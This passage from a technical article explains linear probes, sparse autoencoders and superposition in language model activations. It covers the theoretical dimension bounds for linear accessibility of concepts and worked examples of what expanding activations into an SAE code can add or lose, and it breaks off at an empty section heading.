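# Linear Readability of Concepts in Sparse Autoencoder Dictionaries

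## Activations, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained neural networks, apply SAEs mostly to language models, hoping that each number in the list will track one thing a person could name, such as French text or a legal citation. A linear probe is an older and simpler tool, a classifier that predicts a named property from a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state. Does a property become easier to predict from a weighted sum once an SAE has rewritten that state, and what can we learn from the answer about how the network represents the property?

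### Activations and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that is common in SAE research, has 26 layers and uses vectors with 2,304 entries, according to the model description in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). Many SAE studies work on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. A "raw activation" is the vector before any SAE has processed it.

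A concept is a property of inputs that someone can label. For example, "the text is in French" is a concept because a competent reader can mark each text 1 or 0. *Position* (2025), an article on using SAEs for discovery, similarly defines concepts by natural-language descriptions. The definition does not require the network to have a matching internal variable; whether it has one is an empirical question.

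The concepts in published tests range from trivial to hard. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. These labels indicate, for example, whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether one sentence logically entails another. Because a text has many tokens, and therefore many activations, an experimenter has to choose which to use. Kantamneni and colleagues used the activation at the last token because the model had by then processed everything the label depends on.

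### Linear probes and how to score them

The usual linear probe is logistic regression. For an activation $x$ it computes a score $w\cdot x+b$, with one weight in $w$ for each entry of $x$ and a single offset $b$, and turns the score into a probability:

$$p(\text{French}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The points with score 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that cuts the space of activations in two. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the log loss on labelled examples, where $y$ is the label (1 or 0) and $p$ the predicted probability:

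$$-\sum \left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

In practice, experimenters penalize large weights. They restrict the probe to a weighted sum because a deep classifier could combine scattered clues in the activation to detect that a text is French. A weighted sum has much less capacity to do this, so its success is better evidence of how information is arranged in the activation.

A probe on Gemma 2 2B has 2,305 numbers to fit, often from fewer labelled examples than that, so it can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Scoring it on held-out examples, which are not used for fitting, guards against this. A concept is linearly readable when a linear rule fitted on some examples predicts it on others to a stated accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues held out at least 100 examples per dataset, and 1,945 on average, and tuned the weight penalty on separate validation data.

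Held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when a concept is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test texts are French. A rule that always answers "no" scores 95%. Now take a probe that flags 60 texts, 40 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 97%, barely better, although it has found most of the French. F1 brings out the difference. It combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are French, here 40/60) with recall (the share of French texts that the probe flags, here 40/50):

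$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The probe gets 0.73, and the rule that always answers "no" gets 0.

Unlike accuracy and F1, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the experimenter puts the cut-off between yes and no. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen French text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text in another language, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every French text above every other text gives 1. Since AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe with an AUC of 1 can still misclassify many texts if the cut-off is poorly placed.

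### Superposition, and why people expected SAEs to help

The simplest way to read a network would be one entry at a time, and it mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause of such mixtures is superposition, the storage of more concepts than the activation has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$ in size, or 0.02. A network could therefore give each of 100,000 concepts its own direction $g_i$ and build the activation as a sum:

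$$x\approx b+\sum_i a_i\,g_i$$

Each $a_i\ge 0$ is the strength of concept $i$ on that input, and $b$ is a constant vector. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) gives this sum as the form of the "linear representation hypothesis" that the SAE literature commonly assumes. Superposition causes interference, which means that a reading along the French direction also picks up a little of every other active concept. If the directions are random and the strengths equal, 100 other active concepts together contribute noise of about 20% of the French signal, and with 10,000 the noise would exceed the signal. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that few concepts are active on any one input. Even then, a linear rule is not guaranteed to recover each strength from the activation.

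In autumn 2023 two groups reasoned that if activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, dictionary learning ought to recover those directions. Dictionary learning is an established family of methods for finding directions whose sparse combinations reproduce a dataset. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They scored each learned direction by having a language model describe it from sample texts and then predict, from the description alone, where else it would be active. By that measure the SAE directions were more interpretable on average than single neurons or directions found by older methods such as principal component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

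Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 directions, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. They hoped that a good decomposition would let people monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behaviour predictably, and show that it was using a given property of its input. They chose a plain autoencoder over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms because it scales to billions of examples, and because a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

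If the dictionary had a French direction and an accurate measure of its strength on each input, one could detect French by looking up a single number instead of fitting 2,304 weights. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if the SAE's entries already correspond to concepts, a probe built on them should have an advantage when labels are scarce, unbalanced or noisy.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

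An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an activation $x$ with $n$ entries becomes a code $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

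A latent is one entry $f_i(x)$ of the code, and it fires when it is non-zero. The vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the dictionary direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires. Papers use these terms differently. Lieberum and colleagues call the directions "latents", and many earlier authors use "feature" for both what the SAE has learned and the concept it supposedly matches. The decoder has the same form as the sum in the superposition hypothesis, with learned directions in place of the network's unknown ones.

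Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. In the 2023 papers, $S$ was the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values; in Gemma Scope, it is the number of latents that fire. The loss does not use concept labels. Accordingly, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering a specified structure as a separate outcome from reconstructing well with a sparse code.

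The function $\sigma$ determines which latents fire, based on their pre-activations. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus an offset. It has the same form as a linear probe's score, but its weights are chosen without labels. Three choices of $\sigma$ are common.

| Rule | Effect on the pre-activations | Code for pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Negative values become 0 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0) |
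| JumpReLU with threshold 1 | Values up to the threshold become 0, larger ones stay as they are | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| TopK with K = 1 | All but the K largest become 0 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) |

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a toy case to show why a threshold above zero can help. When a feature is absent, the reading along its direction is noise from other features, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the feature is present, the reading has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. A ReLU with no offset fires in half of the cases where the feature is absent. A threshold of 1 cuts that to about 16% and misses only about 2% of the cases where the feature is present. A ReLU with an offset of −1 fires in the same cases, but it subtracts 1 from every value it passes, so a true strength of 2 comes out as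 1, while JumpReLU outputs 2.

Width and L0 describe the size of an SAE. Width is the number of latents, $M$, and L0 is the average number of latents that fire on an input. Gemma Scope is a public collection from Google DeepMind with more than 400 SAEs in its main release. It includes SAEs of width 16,384 for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. On the residual stream, an SAE of this width expands the 2,304 entries of an activation into about seven times as many latents, and its encoder and decoder matrices each hold about 38 million weights. At layer 12 of the same model, the widths go up to 1,048,576, or 455 latents for every entry of the raw activation.

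L0 is small even in wide SAEs. One Gemma Scope SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used on Gemma 2 9B has a width of about 131,000 and an L0 of 114, so fewer than one latent in a thousand fires on a typical token. For the successor collection, described in *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Gemma 3 with target L0 values from 10 to 150 and widths from 16,000 to a million.

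### What a probe can read, and from where

An SAE leaves an experimenter with three vectors on which to train a probe: the raw activation $x$, the code $f(x)$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction has as many entries as the raw activation but lacks whatever the SAE failed to capture, the error $x-\hat{x}$. If a probe reads French well from $x$ and poorly from $\hat{x}$, the SAE has discarded part of what the probe relied on. The code is a different kind of object, longer and sparse. Because the decoder is linear, any linear probe on $\hat{x}$ has an exact equivalent on $f(x)$:

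$$w\cdot\hat{x}+b=(W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}w)\cdot f(x)+(w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+b)$$

A poor result from a probe on the code is therefore stronger evidence that the concept is not linearly readable than a poor result from a probe on the reconstruction, if there is enough data to fit the code probe's larger number of weights.

Saying that "the text is in French" is linearly readable can mean that a linear probe can predict it from the raw activation, from all 16,384 latents, or from a few selected latents (k-sparse probing). It can also mean that a single latent fires on French text and not otherwise. If a single latent is enough, so is a small set containing it, and if a small set is enough, so is the whole code, but neither converse holds. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a concept readable from a single latent is also linearly readable from the raw activation, because the latent exceeds a given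 cut-off exactly when its pre-activation, a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, exceeds some threshold. This is not guaranteed for a sum over several latents, because $\sigma$ is applied to each pre-activation before the addition.

Suppose that one latent fires on 60% of French texts and on nothing else. It detects French with perfect precision, an F1 of 0.75 and an AUC of 0.8. If other latents fire on the remaining 40%, a probe on all of them identifies French without error, though no single latent corresponds to French. Cunningham and colleagues found a small example of this in 2023. One latent fired only on apostrophes but missed many of them, and two others covered other contexts, such as the apostrophes in "don't" and "we'll".

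Every such score also depends on the texts in the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire at all on the French for "living room". Testing only in English could not have shown whether the latent responded to the concept of a living room or just to the English phrase.

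## Linear representation and linear accessibility

The superposition hypothesis holds that an activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors (linear representation). Even if this is true, a linear probe may not recover the strength of each concept (linear accessibility). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on sparse synthetic inputs and found that a network needs a nonlinearity to filter out the interference that superposition causes. Yet the same paper describes linear representations as making features "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, quote that passage as an example of treating linear representation and linear accessibility as one claim. They define the two separately and work out how many dimensions a network needs for each.

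### Two definitions

Take $m$ concepts whose strengths on a given text are $z_1,\dots,z_m$. Linear representation means that each concept has a fixed vector $g_i$ and that the activation $x$, with $n$ entries, is the sum of these vectors weighted by the strengths:

$$x=Az=\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,g_i$$

The columns of the matrix $A$ are the concept vectors. Multiplying $A$ by the vector of concept strengths gives the sum from the superposition hypothesis, except that there is no constant vector and the strengths may be negative.

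Linear accessibility concerns the way back, from the activation to the strengths. It means that each concept also has a fixed probe vector $w_i$ whose product with the activation comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true strength. With the probe vectors as the columns of a matrix $B$, the condition is

$$\lVert B^{\top}x-z\rVert_\infty=\max_i\,\lvert w_i\cdot x-z_i\rvert<\varepsilon$$

for every text in some specified set. In the theorems below, that set contains every combination of at most $k$ active concepts out of the $m$, with strengths anywhere between −1 and 1.

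Linear accessibility is a much stricter requirement than a good score on held-out texts. It must hold for all $m$ concepts at once, without exception, and it requires recovering each concept's strength to within a tolerance, whereas a classifier only has to get the label right. If all strengths are 0 or 1, accessibility with a tolerance below 0.5 guarantees that a cut-off at 0.5 classifies every concept perfectly.

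### Interference

Substituting the sum for $x$ into the reading $w_i\cdot x$ gives

$$w_i\cdot x=z_i\,(w_i\cdot g_i)+\sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(w_i\cdot g_j)$$

The first term is the signal, and it equals the true strength if $w_i\cdot g_i=1$. The rest is interference, because each other active concept shifts the reading by its own strength times $w_i\cdot g_j$. An accurate reading therefore requires the probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other concepts. The angles between the concept vectors do not appear in the formula.

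Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose vectors are not perpendicular. Each probe vector is perpendicular to the other concept's vector, so each probe recovers its own concept's strength exactly. For example, let $g_{\text{cat}}=(1,0)$ and $g_{\text{happy}}=(0.6,0.8)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. The probe vectors $w_{\text{cat}}=(1,-0.75)$ and $w_{\text{happy}}=(0,1.25)$ each have a dot product of 1 with their own concept's vector and 0 with the other's. A text with cat strength 0.5 and happy strength 1 has the activation $(1.1,0.8)$. The cat probe gives $1.1-0.6=0.5$ and the happy probe gives 1, both correct. Using the cat vector itself as the probe would give 1.1, more than twice the true strength.

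Garg and colleagues give a more extreme construction in which all concept vectors are nearly parallel, all probe vectors are nearly parallel, and each concept's own two vectors are nearly perpendicular. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors $c_i$, then add a large multiple of one shared vector to every concept vector and a large multiple of a different shared vector to every probe vector. The two shared vectors are nearly perpendicular, so they contribute almost nothing to any product $w_i\cdot g_j$, and the readings stay accurate. The construction needs long vectors. If all concept and probe vectors have length 1 and the tolerance shrinks towards zero, each concept's two vectors have to coincide and different concepts have to be perpendicular. The distinction between concept and probe vectors also matters for SAEs, because a latent's encoder weights often differ from its dictionary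 direction. Garg and colleagues note confusion about which of these is the "true" one.

Two concepts can be represented in two dimensions without superposition. When the number of concepts $m$ exceeds the number of dimensions $n$, some interference is unavoidable. The products $w_i\cdot g_j$ form an $m\times m$ matrix, $B^{\top}A$. Reading arbitrary strengths perfectly would require this matrix to be the identity, which has rank $m$, but its rank is at most $n$. The minimum interference then depends on the number of dimensions and the number of concepts active at once.

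### How many dimensions each decoder needs

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Its classical results, from 2006, cover the case where the representation is linear but the decoder need not be. Given $x$, the decoder looks at all strength vectors $z'$ that satisfy $Az'=x$ and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For a suitable $A$, this recovers every $k$-sparse $z$ exactly, with a number of dimensions on the order of

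$$n\approx k\log\frac{m}{k}$$

The decoder solves a new optimisation problem for every activation (per-sample sparse inference), and its output is not a linear function of $x$.

For a fixed linear decoder, Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions has to be at least on the order of the left-hand expression below, and that the order of the right-hand one is enough:

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad k^2\log m$$

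In both settings the number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm, so a layer can hold exponentially more concepts than it has dimensions, even if linear probes must read all of them. Doubling the number of active concepts, $k$, roughly doubles the dimensions that the nonlinear decoder needs but nearly quadruples those that the linear decoder needs.

The proof that $k^2\log m$ is enough uses random vectors. Each concept's probe vector equals its concept vector, whose entries are $\pm 1/\sqrt n$ with independent random signs, so each vector has length 1. The inner product of two different vectors is an average of $n$ random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, its size exceeds a limit $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-n\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so when $n$ is above $4\ln m/\mu^2$, some choice of vectors keeps every pair within the limit. At most $k$ active concepts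 interfere with any reading, each by at most $\mu$, so setting $\mu=\varepsilon/k$ keeps the total within $\varepsilon$ and gives $n\approx 4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$. The square appears because the argument allows all $k$ contributions to have the same sign, so each must be $k$ times smaller than the tolerance, and inner products of random vectors shrink only with the square root of $n$.

The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of concept and probe vectors. Garg and colleagues work with the matrix $B^{\top}A$ rather than the concept vectors alone, since nearly parallel concept vectors can be harmless. A 2003 theorem of Alon shows that a square matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If $n$ is too small to allow that rank, every group of about $m/4k$ concepts contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$.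 Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then gives a minimum number of such pairs overall, which is large enough that some probe receives interference above $\varepsilon/k$ from at least $2k$ concepts. At least $k$ of those push the reading in the same direction. On a text where only $k$ such concepts are active, all at full strength, the probe's own concept is absent but its reading is off by more than $\varepsilon$.

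### A million concepts, 100 of them active

To make the formulas easier to compare, the table gives their values for a million concepts with 100 active at a time. It uses natural logarithms and sets every unknown constant to one.

| Decoder | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear (sparse optimisation), enough | $k\log(m/k)$ | about 920 |
| Linear, at least | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ | 20,000 |
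| Linear, enough | $k^2\log m$ | about 138,000 |

The growth rates in this comparison are reliable, but the numbers don't show that Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, could store a million concepts for a nonlinear decoder and not for linear probes. The true constants may be far from one, and they depend on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.5, the random construction above needs about 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than if each concept had its own dimension. The lower bound also does not strictly cover this example, because its proof requires $\varepsilon>\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. The right-hand side is 2.24 here, and strengths from −1 to 1 span a range of only 2. With a million concepts and a tolerance of 0.5, the theorem applies up to 36 active concepts. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they mostly have in mind values of $k$ around $\log m$, or about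 14 for a million concepts.

### Adding a bias and an activation function

A neuron in a network computes more than a weighted sum. It adds an offset and applies a function such as ReLU, and one might hope that this is enough to filter out the interference. Garg and colleagues show that it barely helps. They consider concepts that are simply present or absent and ask only that each reading $w_i\cdot x$ fall above some threshold $t_i$ when concept $i$ is present and at or below it otherwise. Even for this easier task, the number of dimensions has to grow at least as fast as $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. (They state the result for $k<\sqrt m$, but the proof reuses a step that needs $m$ to be larger than about $4k^3$.)

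The same bound applies to any increasing activation function $\sigma$, because the output $\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$ is positive exactly when $w_i\cdot x$ exceeds some threshold, as with a single ReLU latent.

### Worst case and typical case

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives a much milder requirement for linear decoding, on the order of $k\log m$ dimensions. At first sight this contradicts the lower bound of Garg and colleagues. Vompa's decoder is as simple as possible, since it uses each concept's own vector as the probe. If the activation contains no noise, the condition is

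$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that at least one of the $m$ readings misses its true strength by $\varepsilon$ or more. For a million concepts, 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this gives about 15,300 dimensions, with no unknown constants.

The two results concern different problems. Vompa fixes the set of active concepts first, then draws the concept vectors in random directions, independently of that set. Interfering contributions therefore have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total grows with $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$, and the required $n$ grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. Garg and colleagues let the designer choose the vectors first, but require accuracy for every set of active concepts, including the worst case.

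There are about $10^{442}$ ways to choose 100 concepts from a million, so if each set has a 1% chance of failure, about $10^{440}$ sets are expected to fail. In 15,300 dimensions, the product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.008 in size. If 100 active concepts are picked without regard to their vectors, their total interference is typically $0.008\times\sqrt{100}$, or 0.08. But the 100 concepts whose vectors point furthest towards a particular probe average about 0.032 each, and together they produce a reading of 3.2 for a concept that is absent. Vompa's bound allows this because such a set is extremely unlikely to come up by chance, while the bound of Garg and colleagues rules it out.

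The more relevant result for a language model depends on how its vectors relate to its texts. Vompa tested the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 concepts in up to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. The predicted failure rates approached the observed ones as failures became rare, but these simulations also used random directions. Vompa concedes that real models need not have uniformly spread concept vectors and calls the link to language models speculative. A network learns its vectors from the same kind of text that determines which concepts occur together, so there is little reason to expect the vectors to be independent of those co-occurrences.

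Even under Vompa's assumptions, 2,304 dimensions guarantee accurate readings for only about 15 active concepts out of a million. With 100 active at full strength, interference has a typical size of about 0.21. A single probe would still have an AUC above 0.999 on randomly chosen texts. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the million probes would mark about 8,000 of the 999,900 absent concepts as present in any given text, along with nearly all of the 100 that are present. A probe for one concept can therefore pass a test on balanced data while the full set of probes gives a badly wrong description of each text.

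### When interference helps

Both results treat interference as an error. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that interference can also carry useful information when concepts tend to occur together. They built a setting in which linear representation holds by construction. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. A linear encoder compresses this list into a much shorter vector, and a decoder with a ReLU is trained to reconstruct the list. Because the words are the concepts, the true strength of each concept is known exactly.

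In the trained networks, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas" when both were present. In the interference formula, the product of Christmas's probe vector with December's concept vector is positive, and December is usually active when Christmas is, so this extra contribution tends to be correct. In the extreme case, the strengths of all $m$ concepts vary in no more than $n$ independent ways. A linear decoder can then recover them all exactly, even when $m$ is much larger than $n$, because the combinations of strengths that would cause errors never occur.

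Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition by the kind of decoder needed to recover the concepts. A concept is in linear superposition if its vector overlaps with those of other concepts but a linear decoder can still recover its strength to a stated accuracy. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can reach that accuracy. They measure accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variance in a concept's strength that the decoder accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Unlike the tolerance used by Garg and colleagues, $R^2$ is an average over real texts, so rare combinations of concepts hardly affect it.

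The months of the year were in linear superposition, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no two of their vectors were perpendicular. In a network that compressed the 10,000 words into 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues required an $R^2$ of 0.5 and found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. So even in a system whose representation is linear by design, most of the words that could be recovered at that level needed a non-linear decoder.

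A linear probe that benefits from correlations between concepts can score well on natural text but fail on unusual combinations. The word "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on ordinary text, but close to zero when the input contained the word alone. The network had hardly stored "Beatles" separately and inferred it largely from the surrounding words. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of an input where familiar associations no longer help. Prieto and colleagues note that their setting is much simpler than a language model, and they cannot fully explain when a network exploits correlations and when it filters out interference.

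### Represented, but out of a linear probe's reach

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, gives a very small example of non-linear superposition. Two independent concepts share a single dimension, with $x=z_1-z_2$, and each is present with probability $p$. A ReLU decoder takes the positive part of $x$ as the first concept's strength and the positive part of $-x$ as the second's. It errs only when both concepts are present and cancel out. For $p=0.01$ its $R^2$ is 0.99, while that of the best linear decoder is exactly 0.5, however rare the concepts are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear probe score does not show that a concept is absent from the representation.

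The example also shows that a linear probe's success depends on what it has to recover. A linear decoder fails to recover the first concept's strength, but a linear classifier can detect whether the concept is present by checking whether $x$ exceeds 0.5. This classifier makes the same rare errors as the ReLU decoder.

The classifier can also fail. Suppose three concepts share one dimension, with vectors 1, 2 and 4, and at most one is present at a time. The activation $x$ is then 0, 1, 2 or 4, and its value identifies which concept, if any, is present. A linear probe detects the third concept perfectly, because that concept is present exactly when $x$ exceeds 3. The first is present only at $x=1$, which lies between 0 (nothing present) and 2 (the second concept), so no single cut-off isolates it, however much labelled data the probe has. A linear probe on the outputs of two ReLU units can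 isolate it, because $\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1)$ equals 1 at $x=1$ and is zero or negative at the other three values.

No decoder can separate inputs that produce the same activation. Shi and colleagues place three concept vectors in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. A ReLU decoder reads any one active concept perfectly, but when all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero and the activation is the same as if none were present. An expansion computed from the activation cannot restore the lost distinction. It can make a concept newly readable only if the activation still distinguishes the concept's presence from its absence and a linear probe on the raw activation fails to detect the difference. If the raw probe already succeeds, an SAE can at most make the concept easier to read, for example from fewer labelled examples or from a single latent.

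## What expansion into a sparse dictionary can add

An SAE computes its code from the activation alone, so any rule that detects French from the code can also be used to detect French from the activation, with the encoder as a first step. Expansion adds no information and can only change how simple the rule is.

To see how it might become simpler, consider what a linear probe on the code computes. Let $u_i$ be the encoder weights of latent $i$ and $\beta_i$ its offset. For a ReLU SAE, the probe's score is

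$$v\cdot f(x)+c=\sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i\,\max(0,\;u_i\cdot x+\beta_i)+c$$

A linear probe on the SAE code is a neural network with one hidden layer. The SAE supplies the hidden layer, and the experimenter fits only the output weights $v_i$. Among activations that make the same latents fire, the score is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. These weights change wherever a latent starts or stops firing, so the boundary between "French" and "not French" can bend there, while a raw probe's boundary is flat everywhere. A probe on the code can therefore read some concepts that no raw probe can. But SAE training determines where the boundary can bend, and it uses no labels, so the possible bends may not suit a given concept.

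### What a raw probe loses in the code

Going the other way, does the code keep everything that a raw probe could read? The activation is the reconstruction plus the error $e(x)$, so the score of a raw probe splits in two:

$$w\cdot x+b=(w\cdot\hat{x}+b)+w\cdot e(x)$$

The part in brackets is a probe on the reconstruction. It is exactly equivalent to a probe on the code with weight $w\cdot d_i$ on latent $i$. The code probe misses only $w\cdot e(x)$, the component of the error along $w$.

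The overall size of the error therefore matters less than its direction. Suppose a raw probe scores French texts at about 2 and other texts at about −2. If the error shifts these scores by about 0.5 up or down, hardly any labels change. But if no latent captures the French direction, $w\cdot e(x)$ can make up nearly the whole score, even when the SAE reconstructs 90% of the variance in the activations. The formula also shows only that a good probe on the code exists. An experimenter with 500 labelled texts and 16,384 weights to fit may not find it, and building it from $w$ would require fitting the raw probe first.

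Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE reconstruction error. They collected about 247,000 activations for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest. The activation predicted the squared length of the error well, with an $R^2$ mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, though lower in the first and last few layers. Predictions of the full error vector had an $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72, which fell as SAE width or L0 increased.

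Linearly predictable error can be harmless or serious for a probe. If an SAE shrinks every activation by 10%, the error is exactly $0.1x$, and refitting the probe with larger weights corrects for it. If an SAE leaves out a direction altogether, the error along it is just as predictable, but refitting cannot help because the reconstruction no longer varies along that direction. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give a cosine near 1. They concluded that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. A concept whose probe weights lie in such a subspace could be easy to read from the raw activation and much harder to read from the code.

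The remaining error, which no linear map of the activation predicts, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as width grew at a fixed L0, so the improvement from wider SAEs came from the predictable part. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part. The SAEs trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. This fits the view that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that an SAE has yet to learn, although the differences are modest. All these figures are averages over many directions, and results for a particular concept may be much better or worse.

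### A concept between two others

A small example shows what a code can add. Suppose a network with a two-dimensional activation $(x_1,x_2)$ represents three languages as directions, with French at 0°, Catalan at 45° and Spanish at 90°. Each text is in at most one of these languages, and the strength of its representation can vary. French at strength 1 gives the activation $(1,0)$, Spanish at strength 1 gives $(0,1)$, and Catalan at strength 0.5 gives about $(0.35,0.35)$.

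This Catalan point lies inside the triangle whose corners are French, Spanish and the origin (no active language). A line with all three corners on one side has the whole triangle on that side, so no linear probe can separate this Catalan text from the other three cases. If Catalan always had strength 1, its activation would be $(0.71,0.71)$, outside the triangle, and a line could isolate it.

A single ReLU latent fails for the same reason, since it exceeds any given cut-off only on one side of a line. Top-1 selection succeeds if the encoder weights equal the three concept vectors and there are no offsets. French at strength 1 gives the Catalan latent a pre-activation of 0.71, while the weak Catalan text gives it only 0.5, so a fixed cut-off fails. But French at strength 1 also gives the French latent a pre-activation of 1, so Top-1 selection removes the Catalan latent. On the Catalan text,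 the French and Spanish latents have pre-activations of only 0.35, so the Catalan latent is kept, with its correct strength of 0.5.

ReLU latents can also isolate Catalan if a linear probe combines two of them:

$$\max(0,x_2)-\max(0,x_2-x_1)$$

| Text | Activation | Catalan latent, Top-1 | $\max(0,x_2)$ | $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
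| French, strength 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catalan, strength 0.5 | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Spanish, strength 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference between the two latents is 0.71 times the Catalan strength, and zero for the other languages. The two latents could belong to an SAE with no reconstruction error if it also had a third latent, $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, and the three latents had dictionary directions $(1,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, respectively. No latent in this SAE corresponds to Catalan, because the one that fires on Catalan also fires on Spanish, yet a linear probe on the code reads Catalan perfectly.

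This bears on Vompa's claim that standard SAEs "operate in a linear decoding regime". The claim rests on a theorem by Garg and colleagues that an increasing activation function barely reduces the number of dimensions needed. That theorem covers one weighted sum passed through one such function, which describes a single ReLU or JumpReLU latent. It does not cover TopK, where whether a latent fires depends on the pre-activations of the others, or the weighted sum of several latents that a linear probe on the code computes. Vompa's claim is therefore too broad as a general statement about SAEs. But three languages in a plane, with only one active at a time, are an easy case, and this example does not show how well an SAE performs when several concepts are active at once.

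### The amortisation gap

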